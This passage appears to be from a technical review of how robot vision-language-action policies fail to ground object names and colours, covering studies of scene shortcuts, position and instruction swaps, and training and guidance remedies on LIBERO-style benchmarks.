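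These success rates don't show how often the robot chose the wrong object. Gadre and colleagues divided the failures into never seeing the target, seeing it without recognising it, and planning a bad route. They had no category for driving to the green apple. For a rough comparison, suppose the OWL-ViT robot ignored appearance and went to whichever apple it found first. If the second apple made it no more likely to find one, its success rate would halve from 26.4% to about 13%. If it had an independent 26.4% chance of finding each apple, it would find at least one in 46% of trials and succeed in 23%. The observed 19.4% lies between these figures, so the robot may not have used the descriptions at all.

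Pooling across objects is a poor explanation for confusing two apples that are far apart, because a crop or a detected box normally contains only one of them. In the earlier example, a crop of the red key alone scores 2 for "red key", while a crop of the blue key or the red ball scores 1, because cropping has already tied each colour to its object. But if the colour vectors are only 0.3 times as long as the object vectors, the red key scores 1.09, the blue key 1.00 and the red ball 0.09. A little noise could then send the robot to the blue key, though hardly ever to the red ball. The threshold makes this worse because Gadre and colleagues set it using plain object names, and a robot that sees the blue key first may stop there without ever seeing the red one.

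CLIP also mixes up objects in heatmaps. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, gave CLIP a picture containing a red square and a green circle. For "a green circle", the heatmap picked out the circle. For "a green square", which the picture did not contain, it picked out both objects, so a robot steering by the heatmap would have had two false targets. The researchers suspect that single neurons in CLIP respond to several features at once, but they found only a weak correlation between this overlap and errors.

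Later work raised the average Pasture score only slightly. The best CoW succeeded in 21.1% of all trials, and the method in *Reliable Semantic Understanding for Real World Zero-shot Object Goal Navigation* (2024) reached 23.0%.

### Maps that store a vector for each object

Other robots build a 3D map that they can later search with a phrase. According to *3D Feature Distillation with Object-Centric Priors* (2024), the usual method takes CLIP features from individual pixels or from crops of several sizes and averages them at each point of the map. A crop larger than the key may include the ball, so averaging could add the ball's colour to the key's part of the map. The paper's method uses each object's outline to keep its features separate.

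Attributes can be hard to match even after the objects are separated. *OpenScan* (2024) describes a system that could find a piano by name but not by the property of having 88 keys. CLIP's similarity score was lower for the property than for the name.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness with much better controls in *FRAME*. They computed one SigLIP embedding from a picture of each object in simulated homes, then searched the embeddings using phrases such as "the large metal storage furniture". Homes had about 118 objects on average, many of which matched all but one word of the phrase. Direct matching ranked a correct object first for 46.4% of queries and in the top five for 83.9%.

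They then trained a small network for each attribute, such as metal or large, to estimate from the same embeddings whether an object had it, and added up the estimates for the attributes in the phrase. This raised the share of correct first choices to 77.8% on combinations that had not occurred in training. When they split the phrase but used SigLIP's text encoder to match each attribute to the embedding, instead of training these networks, the share was only 35.7%. The image embeddings therefore contained much of the missing information, but comparing them with text did not recover it. Material was an exception, because even the trained networks recognised it poorly. Colour was not among the 47 attributes, so the figures may not hold for objects described by colour, such as red keys.

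### Policies that receive every patch

VLAs don't normally compare a phrase with a pooled vector. In $\pi_{0.5}$, a SigLIP encoder passes all its patch vectors to a language model, which can weight some patches more than others, as the foveated readout does. The encoder can still be at fault in such a policy, but the fault takes a different form and needs a different check.

| What the robot uses | Encoder fault that could cause a wrong reach | Result that would support this explanation |
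|---|---|---|
| One vector for the whole view | Colours and objects mixed together | The error disappears when the other objects are removed |
| One vector for each crop or mapped object | Colour too weak in the match | Separate pictures of the red and blue keys get nearly equal scores |
| All patches, passed to a language model | Colour or shape missing from the patches | A probe on the patches also fails |

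Few studies of robot policies include such checks. Gadre and colleagues compared their robots with an earlier policy that had learned to navigate using a frozen CLIP encoder, but they tested that policy only with plain object names. Its 8.1% success rate on unfamiliar kinds of object therefore doesn't show how well it handles colours.

*InstructMove* (2026) examined 18 trials in which $\pi_{0.5}$ failed to reach the named object. In 15 of them it lifted a distractor that shared the target's colour, shape or another obvious cue. When told to pick up a yellow lemon, for example, it went for a yellow lotion bottle. The policy acted on "yellow" and neglected "lemon", but it did not attach the colour to the wrong object, since the bottle was yellow. An example of a binding error would be going to a white bottle beside a lemon when asked for a yellow bottle.

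*ManipScope* (2026) recorded the first object that a robot touched with measurable force. When the instruction identified the target by colour, $\pi_{0.5}$ chose correctly in 15 of 20 trials, and four other robot policies did so in 10 to 13. GPT-6 chose correctly in 19 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 13. GPT-6's score suggests that the colours were visible enough, but 20 trials are too few to rank most of the others.

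Based on the foveated probes, SigLIP's patches probably encode the colour of a large object in plain view. But those probes used an unmodified encoder, and robot training, often on narrow sets of demonstrations, may change the encoder or how the policy uses its output.

In some cases the encoder is an even less likely cause. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot in which a detector finds the candidate objects and a vision-language model chooses among them. When told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, the robot picked up the one next to the ramekin. The detector had found the candidate bowls, but the model chose the wrong one. The bowls differed in position, so confusing colours could not have caused the error. In another trial the model chose the correct bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it.

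## Robot arms given a new instruction in a familiar scene

A policy that has learned a scene shortcut can go to the wrong object even when its image encoder works perfectly. Suppose the robot always had to put the ketchup in a basket in one scene. For an instruction swap, the experimenter sets up the same scene, with a carton of milk also in reach, and tells the robot to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". A policy that uses the words goes to the milk, but one that has learned the scene shortcut goes to the ketchup, the *habitual object* in that scene.

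### Success without an instruction

The ordinary success rate can't distinguish these policies, since both go to the ketchup when the instruction names it. Fang and colleagues tested how much policies fine-tuned on LIBERO depend on the instruction by removing it at test time. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 51.7%. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without any instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. They then repeated the experiment on LIBERO.

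| Policy (% of trials successful) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed at test time | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, instruction removed at test time | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| Lian and colleagues' baseline | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
| Same, trained and tested without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

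Goal is the exception. Its ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that picks one without an instruction will be right about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

Removing the instruction is still a poor substitute for changing it, because an empty instruction is also unfamiliar input and can disrupt a policy that wouldn't follow a new instruction. The older $\pi_0$'s success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5% without an instruction, but that drop may not mean it depends heavily on the words. When Fang and colleagues gave $\pi_0$ instructions for different tasks in LIBERO scenes, it still completed the habitual task in 45.0% of trials, so a wrong instruction apparently disrupted its habitual behavior less than no instruction did.

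### LIBERO-CF and the habitual object

Those trials come from LIBERO-CF (the letters stand for "counterfactual"), which Fang and colleagues released in February 2026. It assigns 50 new tasks to LIBERO's layouts, and the researchers ran each task 50 times. The tasks form four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) names objects that were only background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object from the one the robot normally picks up.
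- CF-Long (10 tasks) uses longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) names objects that did not appear in fine-tuning at all.

Fang and colleagues call their contact-based reach rate the grounding rate, and they also calculated it for the habitual object. A robot can touch both the instructed object and the habitual one in a single trial, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

On average across the suites, $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and the habitual object in 65.6%. It completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%, so once it touched the habitual object, it usually completed the old task. It touched the named object far more often in CF-Long (51.6% of trials) than in CF-Object (11.4%).

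These failures could mean that $\pi_{0.5}$ didn't recognise the named objects or couldn't handle them. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the habitual object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. The share of trials in which $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the named object rose from 39.3% to 68.5%, and its success rate from 24.4% to 54.4%. In many of the failed trials, the policy probably had the necessary skill but went to the habitual object instead. Part of the gain may have come from having one fewer wrong object to touch. Even with the habitual object removed, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials, up from 6.8%.

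### Replacing one word in the instruction

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) ran a more tightly controlled swap in *Encoded but Not in Control*. In ten LIBERO-Object scenes, each with six objects in reach, they changed only the name of the object to pick up. The destination and the kind of movement stayed the same, and every object had appeared in training. They recorded which object the robot made a committed approach to or tried to handle, a looser criterion than touching.

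The researchers tested two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will look as the robot moves. They then repeated the test with the VLAs on real arms in six scenes.

| Test | Policy | Went to the named object (%) | Went to the habitual object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF, gripper touches the object | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 |
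| | $\pi_0$ | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8 | 65.6 |
| LIBERO-Object scenes, committed approach | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Six real scenes, committed approach | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

A robot that chose at random among the six objects would go to the named one in about 17% of trials. In simulation, all four policies did worse, going to the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Learning to predict images gave the world-action models no advantage.

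The policies did respond to language, though. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, built from templates and unrelated words, and scored the robot on its original task. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell to 66.4% on Spatial, 64.9% on Object, 78.6% on Long and 11.7% on Goal, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found with no instruction.

On LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 still completed the old task in 90.9% of trials when the instruction named another object in the scene, but in only 52.8% when the instruction was a random sentence. The words clearly affect the policy, and probes could still identify the named object from its internal activity, but the new name almost never changed which object it picked up.

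Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing only the nouns with random ones. $\pi_{0.5}$'s score fell by less than two points on Object and Spatial, and from 98.0% to 81.5% on Goal. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the program replaced only nouns on a list of 45, which includes "basket" but not "milk", "ketchup" or "stove". Some instructions therefore seem to have kept the name of their target, and "turn on the stove" would not have changed at all.

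### Why imitation leaves the words idle

Lian and colleagues explain the habit by splitting the policy into two factors. With $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the movement,

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell) = p(a\mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}.$$

The factor $p(a\mid v)$ is the robot's habit, meaning what it usually does in a scene that looks like this. The fraction is the probability of the instruction given both the image and the movement, divided by its probability given the image alone. If a scene has only ever had one task, the image alone determines the instruction, so both probabilities equal 1 and only the habit remains.

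The same point can be put in bits. The information that the instruction adds about the movement, once one has seen the image, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v).$$

At the start of a task, the right-hand side is the scene entropy defined earlier. When this entropy is zero, as in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, using the instruction does not help a policy fit the demonstrations.

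### Counterfactual labels

One remedy is to raise that limit by pairing the same image with several instructions. Recording the extra demonstrations is expensive, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate them from existing recordings. For a robot arm, the method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model examines a recording and proposes another task that the robot could have done. If the robot put the corn in a pot and there is also a plate in view, the model might propose "put the corn on the plate".
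2. A second model turns the proposal into a simple command, such as "move the corn to the plate".
3. A policy trained on simple commands generates the movement.
4. The program adds the original image, the new instruction and the new movement to the training data.

If an image ends up with four equally common instructions, each calling for a different movement, the instruction carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information about the movement, up from zero before.

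Glossop and colleagues generated about 500,000 such examples from 60,000 recordings in Bridge, a public dataset of robot manipulation. On a real arm with distractors on the table, a policy trained on the enlarged dataset succeeded about twice as often as one trained on the original. The policy trained on the original dataset often wavered between two plausible tasks. In an experiment with a wheeled robot, the method raised success by 27 percentage points.

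Human judges rated only about 70% of the new navigation labels as accurate, and a common fault was a generated movement that would probably have ended in a collision. CAST also creates no new images, so the policy is never trained on how the scene would look once the arm had started towards the plate. The arm experiment covered only six tasks, with ten trials per task for each policy, and measured success rather than which object the robot reached.

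Training on real demonstrations may not fully fix the problem either. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added data for new tasks in unchanged layouts. Success rose from 0% to 90% with training on a single task, but only to 28% with training on many. The 90% may be weak evidence that the policy uses language, because a policy trained on one new task could learn to perform it regardless of the instruction. Training on many tasks better tests whether the policy can choose between them.

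### LangForce's training objective

LangForce instead tries to get more from existing data by changing what training rewards. Its language model reads input in order, and each item can draw only on earlier ones. Lian and colleagues add 64 special tokens, and the action component receives only the model's output for those tokens. They run the model in two ways during training:

- With the order image, tokens, instruction, the tokens contain information only from the image. The action component learns the habit from them.
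- With the order image, instruction, tokens, the tokens can also contain information from the words. The robot uses this order when it acts.

Training minimises

$$0.7\,L_{\text{image and words}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{image}} - 0.1\,R,$$

where each $L$ is the error in the predicted movement. The reward $R$ measures how much better the model predicts the instruction with the help of the special tokens than from the image alone. Lian and colleagues intend it to make the policy's movements informative about the instruction, as in the fraction above.

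The trained version of LangForce doesn't quite match this intention. It calculates $R$ with the tokens from the image-only order, which can't contain anything about the instruction that isn't in the image, so in a scene with ten possible tasks they can't show which one the user asked for. Some of the benefit may therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps continued practice at predicting text. After robot training, the ordinary policy produced gibberish in conversation, while LangForce could still solve a math problem.

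Whatever the cause, LangForce helped in several tests, though not on RoboFollow. Its average success on SimplerEnv, a simulator with four tasks, was 66.5%, compared with 55.2% for the baseline. On a real arm, Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce picked and placed the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71. These success rates depend on grasping as well as on choosing the right object, and training already included more than one task in the vegetable scene.

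### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, leaves the policy's training alone and corrects its movements as it runs. It is a form of the classifier-free guidance that failed on RoboFollow. If $a_0$ is the movement without the instruction, $a_\ell$ the movement with it and $\omega$ the scale that amplifies the difference, the robot makes the movement

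$$a = a_0 + \omega\,(a_\ell - a_0).$$

Suppose a movement is a single number, where $+1$ leads to the habitual object and $-1$ to the named one. The policy predicts 0.9 without the instruction and 0.3 with it. The words pull in the right direction, but not far enough:

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | $0.9 + 1 \times (0.3 - 0.9)$ | 0.3, still on the habitual side |
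| 1.5 | $0.9 + 1.5 \times (0.3 - 0.9)$ | 0.0, halfway between the objects |
| 3 | $0.9 + 3 \times (0.3 - 0.9)$ | −0.9, close to the named object |

A larger scale isn't always better. If the policy already predicted −0.9 with the instruction, a scale of 3 would give −4.5, far beyond the object. If the instruction made no difference to the prediction, no scale would help. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made movements inaccurate, and they settled on scales of 1.5 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. A scale of 1.5 can do more on a robot than in this example, because the robot recomputes its movement as it goes, and a small early correction may bring the arm closer to the named object.

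The simplest version computes $a_0$ by running the same policy with the instruction removed. On LIBERO-CF, this raised the share of trials in which $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%. Computing $a_0$ with a separate policy trained only on images raised that share to 46.3% and lowered the habitual object's share from 65.6% to 52.2%, still above the named object's. OpenVLA-OFT's share for the named object rose from 4.7% to 11.3%, but it completed the new task in only 2.1% of trials.

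For a third version, Fang and colleagues trained one policy to produce both movements by randomly hiding the instruction during training. In CF-Spatial, it touched the named object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for ordinary $\pi_{0.5}$. Hiding the instruction seems to have trained the policy to act without relying on it.

Guidance may have helped here and not on RoboFollow because most LIBERO scenes have one habitual task, so the policy's movement without an instruction shows the habit that guidance needs to counteract. But guidance amplifies any effect the instruction has, including a pull towards a memorised place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cautions that a stronger effect does not necessarily bring the robot to the object's current position.

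### Policies with more varied training

Nearly all the failures described so far come from policies fine-tuned on scenes with one task each. Fang and colleagues' own trials on a real arm give a more mixed picture. They started from a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of robot recordings. For most scenes, they fine-tuned it with 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two others.

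When most demonstrations showed a can of Coke, the robot went to the Sprite or the Fanta as instructed in 19 of 20 trials. When there were three identical cups and most demonstrations showed the middle one, it went to the left or right cup as instructed in only 5 of 20 trials and to the middle cup in the other 15. The earlier training may have connected drink names with their appearance firmly enough for the policy to follow them despite the unbalanced dataset, but not done the same for "left" and "right".

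One or two demonstrations of the new task also raised success greatly. On four tasks, two that changed which cup to pick up and two that changed where to put it, success rose from 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations to 8 with one and 22 with two. When guidance was also used, success rose from 8 trials to 20 and 30.

The strongest evidence that $\pi_{0.5}$ can learn to use object names comes from *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned it on 10,000 demonstrations from 500 scenarios in a simulated pick-and-place test. The program chose each scene's four objects at random from a set of 25 and also chose the target at random, so $\pi_{0.5}$ could no longer infer the task from the image alone. On familiar objects in new arrangements, it followed the instruction in 98% of trials, which was scored separately from whether it completed the task.

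The rate fell to 82% with unfamiliar objects, and to 62% when the surroundings were unfamiliar too. In the hardest setting, the robot often grasped a distractor that shared the target's colour or shape. Varied training had largely stopped the robot from reaching for a habitual object, but it still made mistakes about what a new object's name refers to.

Xu and colleagues also report that, on a real arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ and their own policy, APT, performed about as well with changed instructions as with the original ones. The robot had learned to put items in a storage box and close it, and to put a vegetable on a plate, from 30 demonstrations of each task with varied instructions and layouts. For the test, the researchers changed a verb, replaced a noun with a synonym ("tea pouch" for "tea bag"), or exchanged the objects of the two tasks, so that the pepper went into the box and the tea bag onto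 the plate.

Only the trials with exchanged objects test the scene shortcut, because the old movement is still correct when the instruction uses a synonym. The 20 trials were divided among the three kinds of change, and all the objects were familiar. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that $\pi_{0.5}$ always ignores a new object name. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in only 0% to 1% of trials in every suite on LIBERO-PRO's instruction swap, which uses ordinary LIBERO scenes.

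When a single instruction combined the two tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in all 20 trials, often by putting the objects for both tasks in the storage box. Xu and colleagues attributed 12 of the failures to doing the wrong task or switching tasks at the wrong time, and eight to choosing the wrong object or destination within a task. APT succeeded in 13 trials.

APT's training offers another possible remedy. Its action component first learns from images alone while the vision-language model stays frozen. The researchers then add the instructions and train both parts together. They reason that once the component has learned everything it can predict from the image, only the words can reduce its error further. On the LIBERO-PRO instruction swap, the best version of APT succeeded in 62% of Spatial trials but only 12% to 20% in the other suites. LangForce, which they also tested, succeeded in 48% of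 Spatial trials and 10% to 15% elsewhere. Both clearly improve on $\pi_{0.5}$, but policies fine-tuned on LIBERO remain unreliable with either method.

*π0.7* (2026) describes a newer policy that needs no fine-tuning for each task. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, trained it on data from many kinds of robots, homes and tasks, along with web data and videos of people. The company then tested it with instructions that contradicted known patterns in the training data. In the recordings of clearing a table, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a separate tub, so the company asked the robot to do the reverse. It also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings showed only the opposite. $\pi_{0.7}$ did significantly better than $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_{0.6}$ on both tests.

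These tests mostly change where an object should go rather than which object to pick up. $\pi_{0.7}$ also differs from its predecessors in its input as well as in the variety of its data. The input can include notes on the quality and speed of a recording, and generated pictures of what the scene should look like next. Those pictures further improved its performance on unusual descriptions such as "the fruit on the largest plate". The comparison therefore shows that a policy trained on varied data can overcome a habit in that data, but not how much of the improvement came from the variety.

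Even a large dataset can contain the pairing that causes the problem. The $\pi_{0.7}$ paper notes that a model will often ignore language in scenes where the robot always did the same thing. Lian and colleagues found something similar with Bridge and Fractal, two large sets of real recordings. A policy trained without instructions reached a movement error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one trained with them. They call these errors comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instructions helped somewhat.

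The contrast between 98% in Xu and colleagues' randomised scenes and 13% in Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO scenes suggests that the most important factor is whether training pairs similar scenes with several different instructions. The two experiments also differ in their objects, the number of demonstrations and how they score a choice. To measure how much of the failure fine-tuning itself causes, an experimenter could fine-tune two copies of one policy on datasets of equal size, one with a single task per scene and the other with several, then test both with the same instruction swap.

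## Robot arms asked for an object that has been moved

A robot that goes to the milk when asked for milk may have recognized the carton, or it may have gone to the spot where the milk always stood. A position swap can distinguish the two because it moves the milk and puts something else in its old place. An instruction swap can't if the milk is still in its usual spot.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) added position swaps to the standard LIBERO tasks and argues that scores above 90% largely reflect memorised responses. *RageVLA* (2026) explains that in each of the 40 tasks, one of the task's objects swaps starting regions with another object from a fixed list, so the distance moved depends on the pair. A separate test for LIBERO-Object moves only the object to be picked up, by 7 to 35 cm.

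### Combining the two swaps

Swapping two objects' positions isn't enough to distinguish the scene shortcut from the instruction shortcut. Suppose the robot always picks up the soup in one scene, and the experimenter swaps the soup with the butter. A policy that has learned "in this scene, reach left" and one that has learned "for soup, reach left" will both go to the soup's old place and pick up the butter.

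*Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates them by also changing the instruction. Each LIBERO-Object task keeps its target at one of two fixed positions, and the target of one task may stand elsewhere on the table in another task's scene. The researchers chose five scenes containing such an object and asked for it with the exact instruction from its own training task. The robot's destination then shows which rule it followed:

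- the place of the scene's usual target, if it took a scene shortcut
- the place where the requested object stood in its own task, if it took an instruction shortcut
- the requested object itself, if it found the referent

The study tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) fine-tuned on LIBERO and recorded where the gripper first closed. A trial counted as a reach if the gripper first closed on the requested object. The table gives the number of trials that ended at each listed place and omits the few that ended elsewhere.

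| Policy | Trials per test | Position swap: old place | Position swap: moved object | Both changes: scene's usual place | Both changes: requested object's old place | Both changes: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
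| $\pi_0$ | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the position swap, every policy except $\pi_{0.5}$ closed its gripper at the old place in nearly every trial. The policies differed in the combined test, where OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA went where the scene's usual target stood, whatever object the instruction named. The $\pi$ policies responded to the new instruction, but mostly went to a place where the requested object no longer stood.

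Part of this difference may come from fine-tuning rather than from the models. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this comparison were fine-tuned only on LIBERO-Object, where a policy can always infer the task from the scene. The fine-tuning of $\pi_{0.5}$ also included LIBERO-Goal, where a policy has to use the instruction.

The result also makes the instruction swaps described earlier harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ went to the habitual object in 86.5% of those trials. But LIBERO-Object has only two target positions for ten tasks, and if the newly named object and the habitual one shared a position in training, a policy with an instruction shortcut would also go to the habitual object. Instruction shortcuts may therefore explain some of those trials, though probably not all of them. The two studies also scored the robot's choice differently.

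### How far $\pi_{0.5}$ can follow a moved object

The count of 42 reaches by $\pi_{0.5}$ errs on the high side because, in two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object at LIBERO-Object's other target position, where the arm often goes anyway. Without the 14 reaches in those tasks, the count is 28 of 200.

Success also depended heavily on the object. In a larger test of all ten tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the cream cheese in every trial, the butter in 50%, the alphabet soup in 42% and the orange juice in 28%. It never reached the other six objects. The cream cheese and the butter had both been moved to the other target position, so the model may have reached them partly by repeating movements it learned in training.

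$\pi_{0.5}$ also reached objects less often when they had been moved farther. The researchers moved three LIBERO-Goal objects to new places and left their old places empty. $\pi_{0.5}$ reached them in every trial when they had moved less than 20 cm, in 55% of trials at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond that. With ten LIBERO-Object objects, it reached the object in 179 of 200 trials under 20 cm, 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm, and 0 of 246 beyond 30 cm. A policy can handle short moves by starting towards the old place and correcting its path when the object comes into close view, but long moves require it to choose a different destination from the start.

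A robot can choose the right object after a position swap and still fail the task, so a low success rate isn't always evidence of a wrong referent. On the LIBERO-Spatial swaps, $\pi_0$ first closed its gripper on the requested bowl in 90% of trials but completed only 8.4% of the tasks. *RHO* (2026) describes a robot that runs on code written by an AI coding agent. On LIBERO-Object, the robot succeeded in 37.2% of instruction swaps but only 12.2% of position swaps, because its grasping routine was fitted to the old position and did not work at the new one.

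### Five objects and four levels of randomness

All the policies described so far learned from scenes in which objects hardly moved. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) varied how much the objects moved during training. A simulated arm had an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker in front of it and received instructions such as "grasp the apple". The arm makes much the same movement for every instruction, and only the target changes.

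They trained and tested policies at four levels of randomness. At the lowest, each object stays within its own 4 by 6 cm region, which is close to the level in LIBERO. The regions grow to 8 by 12 cm and then 12 by 16 cm. At the highest level, any object can be anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm workspace. To get enough demonstrations, the researchers trained other agents by reinforcement learning, gave them the exact object positions, and recorded their successful grasps.

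Three measures separate choosing an object from grasping it:

- Success: the robot is holding the named object at the end.
- Grasping anything: the robot grasps some object, right or wrong, at any point.
- Reach: the gripper ends within 5 cm of the named object.

The table gives percentages of 100 trials. SmolVLA is a small VLA, about an eighth the size of $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Policy | Placement | Demonstrations | Success | Grasping anything | Reach |
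|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 by 6 cm regions | similar to LIBERO | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 8 by 12 cm regions | 1,000 | 42 | 54 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 12 by 16 cm regions | 5,000 | 48 | 55 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | anywhere | 10,000 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | anywhere | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12 by 16 cm regions | 5,000 | 18 | 22 | 67 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | anywhere | 10,000 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
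| $\pi_{0.5}$ | anywhere | 100,000 | 6 | 15 | 16 |

As long as each object had its own region, SmolVLA nearly always ended up beside the right one, even when it failed to grasp it. Emukpere and colleagues attribute this to the regions, since the word "apple" is enough to identify the apple's part of the table. But the regions can't be the whole explanation. A robot that always went to the middle of a 12 by 16 cm region would be within 5 cm of the object at most

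$$\frac{\pi \times 5^2}{12 \times 16} \approx 41\%$$

of the time, if objects are equally likely to be anywhere in the region. SmolVLA managed 100%, so it must also have used its cameras to find the object within the region.

### Familiar objects in regions new to them

In a second experiment, Emukpere and colleagues used the smallest regions again, but placed each object in three of the five regions during training and in the other two during the test. SmolVLA therefore saw every object and every region in training, but not every pairing of the two.

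| Object and region | Success | Grasping anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Never paired in training | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The results on familiar pairings show that SmolVLA hadn't simply tied each name to one place. The apple could be in any of three regions, so a policy that used only the word could only guess, and would reach the apple about a third of the time. SmolVLA reached it every time, so it must have used something in the scene to choose the region.

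Yet the robot almost never went to the other two regions. Choosing one of the five regions at random would give a reach rate of about 20%, so the 2% rate suggests that the instruction drew the arm to the object's usual regions. The robot still grasped something in 31% of these trials, and since it never finished with the named object, it probably grasped the wrong object in most of them. This is the clearest result in the study, because the regions were familiar and the robot had no new movement to learn.

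### Whether the policies were trained enough

When objects were placed fully at random, training SmolVLA on ten times as many demonstrations did not improve its performance. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the main problem is connecting the instruction to an object, rather than a lack of data or skill. Their control experiment casts doubt on this. With only one object in the workspace, so the robot did not have to choose, SmolVLA still grasped it in only 15% of trials and reached it in 38%.

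With two objects, success fell to 2%, and the share of trials in which the policy grasped anything fell from 24% to 4%. A policy that kept its skill but chose between the objects at random would have grasped something as often as before and succeeded about half as often, in roughly 7% of trials. This policy seems to have lost much of its ability to aim at any object, which looks more like capability misgeneralization, or a skill it never properly learned, than a confident reach for the wrong object.

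Weak training is a plausible cause. The default was 30,000 training steps of 128 examples each, or 3.84 million in total. A demonstration lasts 2.5 seconds at 20 timesteps a second, which gives 50 examples, so the larger dataset of 100,000 demonstrations contains 5 million. With the default, the policy would not have seen all of them even once. The researchers searched over several settings, but not the length of training. They also trained only the action component of $\pi_{0.5}$ and left its image encoder frozen.

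Other results suggest that policies can still follow instructions when objects are placed at random. After training on 10,000 demonstrations in Xu and colleagues' randomised scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the instruction in 98% of trials with familiar objects. Weak training explains the results on unfamiliar pairings much less well, because the same trained policy had a reach rate of 100% on familiar pairings.

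*VLA Grounder* (2026) reports a real-robot result between these extremes. A robot arm controlled by MolmoAct2, a VLA used without further training, faced three objects, with the requested one in a random position. The arm reached the requested object in 26 of 50 trials, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. When a separate network reworded the instructions, for example from "toy baguette" to "brown round object", the count rose to 38, so some of the original errors came from the wording, not the position.

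### Why imitation can't tell finding from looking up

Chen and colleagues explain the instruction shortcut using the earlier distinction between a grounded policy, which finds the referent in the scene, and a lookup policy, which retrieves a familiar movement. LIBERO's demonstrations are equally consistent with both policies.

This follows from what flow matching learns. Let $a$ be the demonstrated movement, $a_0$ the random noise that generation starts from, and $a_t$ a point part of the way between them at time $t$. Given the scene $s$ and instruction $\ell$, the network does best by predicting the average remaining direction,

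$$\mathbb{E}[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell].$$

If the instruction nearly determines the movement, as it does in LIBERO, the scene adds almost nothing to this average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, k(\ell)],$$

where $k(\ell)$ is the stored task whose instruction is most similar. The lookup policy on the right then has nearly the same training error as the grounded one on the left.

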